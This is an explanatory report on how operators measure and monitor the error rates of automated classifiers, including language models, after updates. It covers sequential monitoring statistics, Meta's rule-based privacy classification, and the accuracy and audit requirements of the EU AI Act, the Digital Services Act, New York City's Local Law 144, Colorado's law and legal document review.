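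The June study proves that if inputs can change in any way, a system that learns the correct answer only for cases it decided itself cannot both decide cases regularly and guarantee that it stays below its error limit, because its first decision may already be wrong. Labels for undecided cases can reveal a change sooner, but they too describe only inputs that people have already submitted.

### What to repeat after each change

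The old validation sample is often still partly usable:

| What changed | Old inputs still typical? | Old reference labels still right? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs | No | Yes | Label a new random sample |
| Model, prompt or settings | Yes | Yes | Run the new system on the old sample and set the threshold again |
| Written policy | Yes | No | Relabel the affected cases, then test the revised prompt |
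| People's response to the decisions | No | Yes | Keep labelling new random samples |

A new model is thus the easiest change to check, because the existing labels can be reused. This works only while the sample remains a fair test. If engineers have used it to pick the best of thirty prompts, they need to label new cases.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh one, and measuring how often the outcome changes:

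$$D = \Pr\big[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

For a classifier that labels every case, the error rate can't rise or fall by more than $D$. With two labels, people can find the exact change in the error rate on a sample by reading only the cases where the versions disagree. Suppose the two versions disagree on 100 of 5,000 random posts, and people find that the new version is right on 65 of these and the old one on 35. The new version then makes 30 fewer errors, which lowers the error rate on the sample by 0.6 percentage points. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automating such checks, so that an update that fails them can't go live without a review.

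This requires the organisation to control when updates happen. Model names such as "deepseek-chat" are aliases that the provider can point to a new model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the model behind that name changed over ten documented releases in 19 months. Of the nine providers it examined, five documented a way to request a fixed version, and none gave customers a way to verify that the model answering them was the one described in the provider's published tests. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't fix the version. An organisation that runs an open model on its own hardware can keep the model unchanged, but its inputs and policy will still change.

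### Monitoring with a daily sample

To notice changes in the inputs, somebody has to keep labelling random cases. Running a statistical test every time a new label arrives makes false alarms more likely, because the test's error rate applies to a single test and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this way with a standard test at the 5% level on data in which nothing changed, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs.

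The betting test from the previous section avoids this problem. For monitoring, it bets that the error rate is too high instead of low enough, and the stake, which starts at 1, changes with each label:

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \kappa\,(r_t - \alpha)\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $\kappa$ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate never exceeds $\alpha$, the chance that the stake ever reaches $K$ is at most $1/K$, no matter how often anyone checks it.

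Suppose a platform's classifier decides 8,000 posts a day, with a permitted error rate of 5% and an actual rate of 3%. The platform wants to notice if the rate reaches 10%. The best bet for that is $\kappa = 0.05/(0.05 \times 0.95) \approx 1.05$, which doubles the stake after an error and multiplies it by about 0.947 after a correct label. The platform then proceeds as follows:

1. Each day, people label 50 random posts from those the classifier decided, without seeing its labels.
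2. A new stake of 1 starts every morning, and all earlier stakes keep running.
3. The alarm goes off when any stake reaches 7,300. With 365 new stakes a year, the chance that any of that year's stakes ever causes a false alarm is at most $365/7{,}300 = 5\%$.

The daily stakes are necessary because a stake shrinks while the classifier works well. A day with one error in 50 multiplies the stake by 0.14, so after a month of such days it would be too small to recover quickly. A day with five errors multiplies it by about 2.8, and nine such days raise a new stake above 7,300. The table shows the approximate average delay.

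| Error rate after the change | Labels before the alarm | Delay at 50 labels a day | Delay at 200 labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | No reliable alarm | – | – |
| 10% | 450 | 9 days | 2 to 3 days |
| 20% | 100 | 2 days | Half a day |

At two minutes per post, 50 labels a day take about 600 hours a year. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the classifier makes about 7,200 errors in the nine days before the alarm, roughly 5,000 more than it would have made at 3%. With 200 labels a day, it makes about 1,800 errors before the alarm, but the labelling takes about 2,400 hours a year. Small changes take many labels to detect. Even with a bet tuned to an error rate of 7%, detecting a rise to that rate would take about 2,400 labels on average, or 48 days at 50 a day.

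This monitor counts all errors together, so it would probably not detect when the classifier stops catching rare violations. Detecting that requires a separate monitor that samples posts the way Pinterest does for its prevalence estimates.

An alarm also doesn't show what caused the change. Li's solution is an anchor set, a collection of cases with human labels that the current model labels again at regular intervals. Because the cases and human labels never change, a shift in the model's agreement with them must come from the model or its settings. Li tested the method on a model that scored another system's answers. When Li replaced the scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the scoring model as the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

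Anchor sets can be small if the model gives detailed scores. Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest shift would have taken about 100. A yes-or-no label carries less information than a score out of 1,000, so a classifier probably needs more cases. The anchor set needs no further human labelling, but it can't reveal new kinds of input, so the daily sample is still needed.

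### Meta's fixed rules

Another approach is to use the language model less. In June 2026, Meta described how it classifies the data in its systems so that it can apply privacy protections. The task needs context because a field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs strict protection, or the number of seconds before a temporary file expires. A language model judges new and ambiguous fields. When its judgements and the human-reviewed labels show a stable pattern, the system turns that pattern into a fixed rule, for example that fields with a certain owner and type of content are account data.

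A pattern based on a single property can become a candidate rule with only two matching examples, provided at least 80% of matches have the same label. Each candidate must then pass a test on reviewed labels not used to create it, followed by a trial on live traffic that doesn't affect decisions. A person must approve any rule that could change how sensitive data is protected. Rules now handle about 85% of requests, and the model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computation per request.

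Model updates and variation between runs don't affect that 85%. Meta stores the version of the rules, the prompt and the evidence behind each decision, so engineers can reconstruct an old decision without running the model again. In one review, they did this to find out why a field had received its label. But a wrong rule produces the same error every time, so a repeatable decision isn't necessarily correct.

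Meta therefore checks the system against a frozen set of human-reviewed labels. In one case, a revised classifier seemed to have improved when engineers compared it with labels the same model had produced earlier, but the human-reviewed labels showed that it had moved away from the policy. In another, a trial showed that a broad new rule let the system decide more cases automatically but lowered recall on a sensitive class, so the engineers narrowed the rule before it took effect.

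The design gives up some of the model's ability to interpret each case in context. If a team starts using an existing field for a new purpose, the old rule may still match, and the case never reaches the model. The rules also need revising when the policy changes, while for a model it is sometimes enough to edit the prompt. The 15% that still goes to the model contains the new and ambiguous cases, which are probably the most sensitive to an update. Meta gives no overall error rates for either part.

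The approach would also be harder to apply to social media posts. Database fields have owners, types and recorded origins that a rule can test, whereas the meaning of a post often depends on its wording and on who is speaking to whom. Fixed rules also don't adjust to new behaviour until someone revises them, which matters more when people have a reason to adapt. Even for database fields, Meta has to keep checking a random sample of the cases its rules decide, because a rule can't detect when a field's meaning has changed.

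## What do laws and auditors require?

Few laws require an operator to label a random sample of cases and count the classifier's mistakes. The European Union comes closest, but its rules for hiring, credit and public benefits will not apply until the end of 2027. New York City makes employers publish a statistic that contains no error rate. For more than a decade, lawyers who search through documents for a lawsuit have estimated what their classifiers miss, although no statute tells them how.

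### Accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main testing requirements only to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as filtering job applications, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Other articles require tests against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance and, where appropriate, information about how the system performs on particular groups. A business that prompts a general-purpose model to sort job applications may itself become the provider and take on these duties.

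The EU AI Act does not specify which metric to use or how accurate a system must be, so a provider could report high accuracy for a tool that misses most members of a rare class. Article 15 also requires robustness against errors and inconsistencies, but it does not specify how to measure robustness or require a sample size or margin of error. European standards bodies are developing detailed standards that may fill some of these gaps.

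For most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own system, and only some biometric systems need an outside body to assess them. The provider must also monitor performance after release, though the Act does not require it to regularly have people label a random sample.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for the listed uses now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

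People affected by a high-risk system have a right to an explanation of its role in the decision. The right to contest a decision comes mainly from the EU's older data protection law, which covers decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. If a person merely clicks "accept" on the machine's decision, it is harder to tell whether that right applies.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

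Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language, which would reveal whether a classifier makes far more mistakes in one language than in another. Platforms must use standard reporting templates for data collected since July 2025.

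However, the Act does not define the error rate. A platform that measures it by reversed appeals can report a low figure even if many removals were wrong. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 2,000 posts. It has reversed 2% of all its automated removals and 40% of those appealed. If a random sample showed that 10% of removals were wrong, neither figure would be close, because most people whose posts were wrongly removed never appealed. Appeal figures also omit violations that the classifier left up, because users don't appeal when their own posts stay up.

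The largest platforms must also have an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which is a broader task than measuring a classifier. An auditor could relabel no posts and still confirm that a platform published the required indicators.

This Act gives people the best means of contesting a label. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. All but small platforms must give the user at least six months to appeal internally for free, and they may not decide the appeal by automated means alone. The user can also go to an outside dispute body. By contrast, the humanities grantees whose projects ChatGPT had labelled as DEI never learned about the label.

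### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has completed a "bias audit" of it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes testing for disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group even if nobody intended it.

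The audit's main figure is the impact ratio. For each sex and racial or ethnic group $g$, the auditor computes the selection rate $SR_g$, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{SR_g}{\max_h SR_h}$$

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hiring tool screens 100 men and 100 women and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the ratio for women is $0.40/0.50 = 0.8$. This just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used to spot possible discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it may face a discrimination suit.

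The ratio also varies by chance. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% interval around 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. The law does not require employers to report this interval.

A more basic problem is that the formula contains no reference labels. It counts whom the tool selected, not whom it should have selected. Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women are qualified, and that the tool assesses men well but picks women at random:

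| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 46 | 20 |
| Qualified but rejected | 4 | 30 |
| Unqualified but selected | 4 | 20 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 46 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong decisions | 8% | 50% |

The impact ratio is still 0.8, even though the tool makes over six times as many mistakes about women as about men and rejects 60% of qualified women. If it picked 50 women at random instead of 40, the ratio would be a perfect 1.

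A tool that makes no mistakes can also fail the four-fifths rule. If a pool has equal numbers of men and women, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified, selecting exactly those people gives a ratio of 0.6. A large gap in selection rates is still a good reason to examine how the employer defines "qualified", since the reference labels may come from prejudiced managers. But an audit that reports only this ratio provides no evidence about accuracy, because the ratio measures a difference in outcomes.

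For tools that return a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities in who gets interviewed, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 18 of them are men, women's selection rate is one-ninth of men's.

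### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, some for small groups in which chance alone can produce a low one, so the 53% figure is less alarming than it sounds.

Missing data is a bigger obstacle. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several they outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $x$ applicants are missing from the figures, and $s$ of the $n$ known applicants in a group were selected, the group's true selection rate lies between

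$$\frac{s}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, adding 25 applicants of unknown sex means the women's rate could be anywhere from 32% to 52%. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the ratio could be as low as 0.64 or slightly above 1. In the worst case for each group, where all the missing applicants belong to it and the tool rejected them all, 70% of the ratios in the published audits would have been below 0.8. When the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

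Some audits provided almost no evidence about the tool. An auditor may use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores favour no group on average, however the tool treats real people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they do not guarantee a meaningful test. One auditor graded tools as "passed" although demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

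### Who has to comply, and who checks

Many employers can avoid the audit. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who says that the score counts no more than a recruiter's opinion is therefore exempt, even if the recruiter nearly always agrees with the score. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Because employers have so much latitude in deciding whether the law covers their tools, the missing audits do not prove that the other companies broke it.

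The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and until recently it relied mainly on complaints to do so. New York's State Comptroller called this "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same 32. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line never reached the department.

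The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has also gained money, staff and a research division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement, including over algorithmic decisions. Stricter enforcement would probably increase the number of audits, but they would still report the same ratio.

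Applicants have little protection. The employer must tell them about the tool and say that they can request another selection process, but it does not have to provide one. The law also gives rejected applicants no way to challenge the tool's label.

### Colorado and Workday

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI. The law would have required risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Proskauer, *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*), but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

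Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, for example about jobs, housing, loans or health care. This threshold is lower than New York's, so a score that a recruiter weighs alongside other evidence could count. But DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. Colorado has moved from asking companies to look for errors in advance to letting individuals question decisions afterwards. Individual reviews can correct some wrong labels, but measuring the error rate also requires reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody questioned.

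The new law also stops developers and users of these tools from shifting responsibility for discrimination to each other by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Responsibility is also a central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California over hiring software that Workday sells to many employers. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer, but the court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

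Workday asked the court on November 10, 2026 to break up that group and to refuse class actions on the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments from the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That similarity is weak evidence either way, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of similar older and younger applicants, with and without the feature. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because, according to Workday, the data handed over in the case does not include it. After more than three years of litigation, nobody has published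 an impact ratio for age or an error rate.

The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Private lawsuits like this one have become more important because President Trump directed federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the disparate-impact theory in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports.

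### How lawyers estimate what a classifier missed

In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. A large case can involve millions of emails, so lawyers use classifiers to decide which ones people should read. A federal judge, Andrew Peck, approved this in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012. The opposing side worries that the classifier may have discarded relevant documents, so lawyers review a random sample of the discards, which is called an elusion test.

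Suppose a classifier finds 4,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000. Lawyers read 1,500 randomly chosen discards and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. About 1,000 of the 100,000 discards are therefore relevant, and the estimated recall is

$$\frac{4{,}000}{4{,}000 + 0.01 \times 100{,}000} = 80\%$$

The exact 95% interval for 15 out of 1,500 is about 0.56% to 1.64%. The classifier could therefore have missed between 560 and 1,640 documents, which puts recall between 71% and 88%. If the lawyers read 6,000 discards and found 60 relevant ones, the range for recall would narrow to between 76% and 84%.

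A lawyer who reports only that 99% of the discarded documents were irrelevant has not shown that the search worked. If the classifier had found just 250 relevant documents, the same 1% of relevant documents among the discards would mean a recall of 20%.

The calculation also assumes that all 4,000 documents are relevant and that the lawyers label the sample correctly. Someone who knows a document comes from the discard pile may be quicker to call it irrelevant, particularly if finding a relevant one means more work. To address this, a 2018 order in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation had an expert label a mix of discarded documents and documents the reviewers had already labelled, without knowing where each came from.

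The federal rules call for a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and courts do not require a fixed level of recall. The 2018 order treated an estimated recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review but not as sufficient proof of one. The content of the missed documents matters too, because one decisive email may be more important than a thousand routine ones.

Lawyers now also use language models for this work, with a written description of what is relevant instead of thousands of training labels. Practitioners have largely kept the elusion test, which works the same way whatever produced the labels. The leading rulings concern older software, but they generally let the side handing over the documents choose the method, and that reasoning seems to apply to language models too. Opponents may well ask for things that did not exist in the earlier cases, such as the prompt.

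This practice developed without any court setting out to regulate classifiers. It arose because each side in a lawsuit faces an opponent who has lawyers, a reason to look for missing documents and a judge to complain to. A job applicant rejected by a classifier usually has none of these.

### The regimes compared

| | Measured error rate | Stated confidence | Independent testing | Continued checks | Way to contest a label |
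|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Accuracy and its metrics, chosen by the provider | No | Only for some biometric systems | Yes, by the provider | Explanation; data protection law covers fully automated decisions |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, but undefined | No | Yearly audit of the largest platforms | Regular reports | Reasons, appeal and outside dispute body |
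| New York City, Local Law 144 | No, only selection rates | No | Yes | Yearly audit | No, only a request for another process |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No general duty | No | No general duty | Mainly records | Human review |
| US discrimination law, as in *Mobley* | Not in advance | Not in advance | Experts, once there is a lawsuit | No | Lawsuit |
| Legal document review | Usually an estimate of recall | Often a margin of error | Sometimes, by agreement or court order | Usually one check per search | Objection in court |

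None of the five legal regimes requires a margin of error, so an operator can report a rate measured on 50 cases in the same form as one measured on 50,000.

### Should the duties be stricter?

The main argument for stricter testing is that operators have little reason to look for certain errors. A platform hears from users whose posts it wrongly removed, but an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The applicant can't find out either, because that would take records of many other applicants. New York's experience also suggests that a vague audit requirement produces weak evidence. If the law doesn't say which cases to test and how to label them, employers can satisfy it with pooled or invented data.

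Business groups object mainly to the cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain high-risk systems. In Colorado, many technology companies warned that the 2024 law would make firms avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

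These objections apply to some duties more than others. Reading 1,500 cases at two minutes each takes 50 hours, which is a small expense for a company that uses a classifier on millions of people but a real burden for a firm that hires ten people a year. Measuring missed cases of a rare class takes far longer, and could require 30,000 cases and 1,000 hours. A duty that grows with the number of decisions and the harm from an error would answer much of the objection. A separate objection is that the law is too broad. In City of New York's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one assessment company complained that the law could cover virtually any hiring test. The city's eventual definition is too narrow, because an employer can avoid the law by giving the score no more weight than any other factor.

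Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding a prompt or a list of missed violations than for withholding an error rate. A list of the violations that a moderation system misses would help people evade it, but knowing only that it misses 10% of them would not. An auditor can examine the details in confidence while the public sees the error rates, the sample size and how the sample was drawn. The Digital Services Act already works roughly like this, since it lets the largest platforms remove confidential information from the audit reports they publish.

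Companies may also avoid testing because finding a large difference between groups would create evidence for a future plaintiff. DLA Piper suggests that New York employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which can keep the findings out of court. This is sensible advice for the client, but applicants may never see the most candid assessment of a tool. A law that required every company to test would at least prevent companies from protecting themselves by not testing.

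Testing for group differences requires data on race, sex or age, which many operators do not hold or hesitate to collect. The Digital Omnibus widened the EU's legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But applicants can still decline to provide it, as many did in New York.
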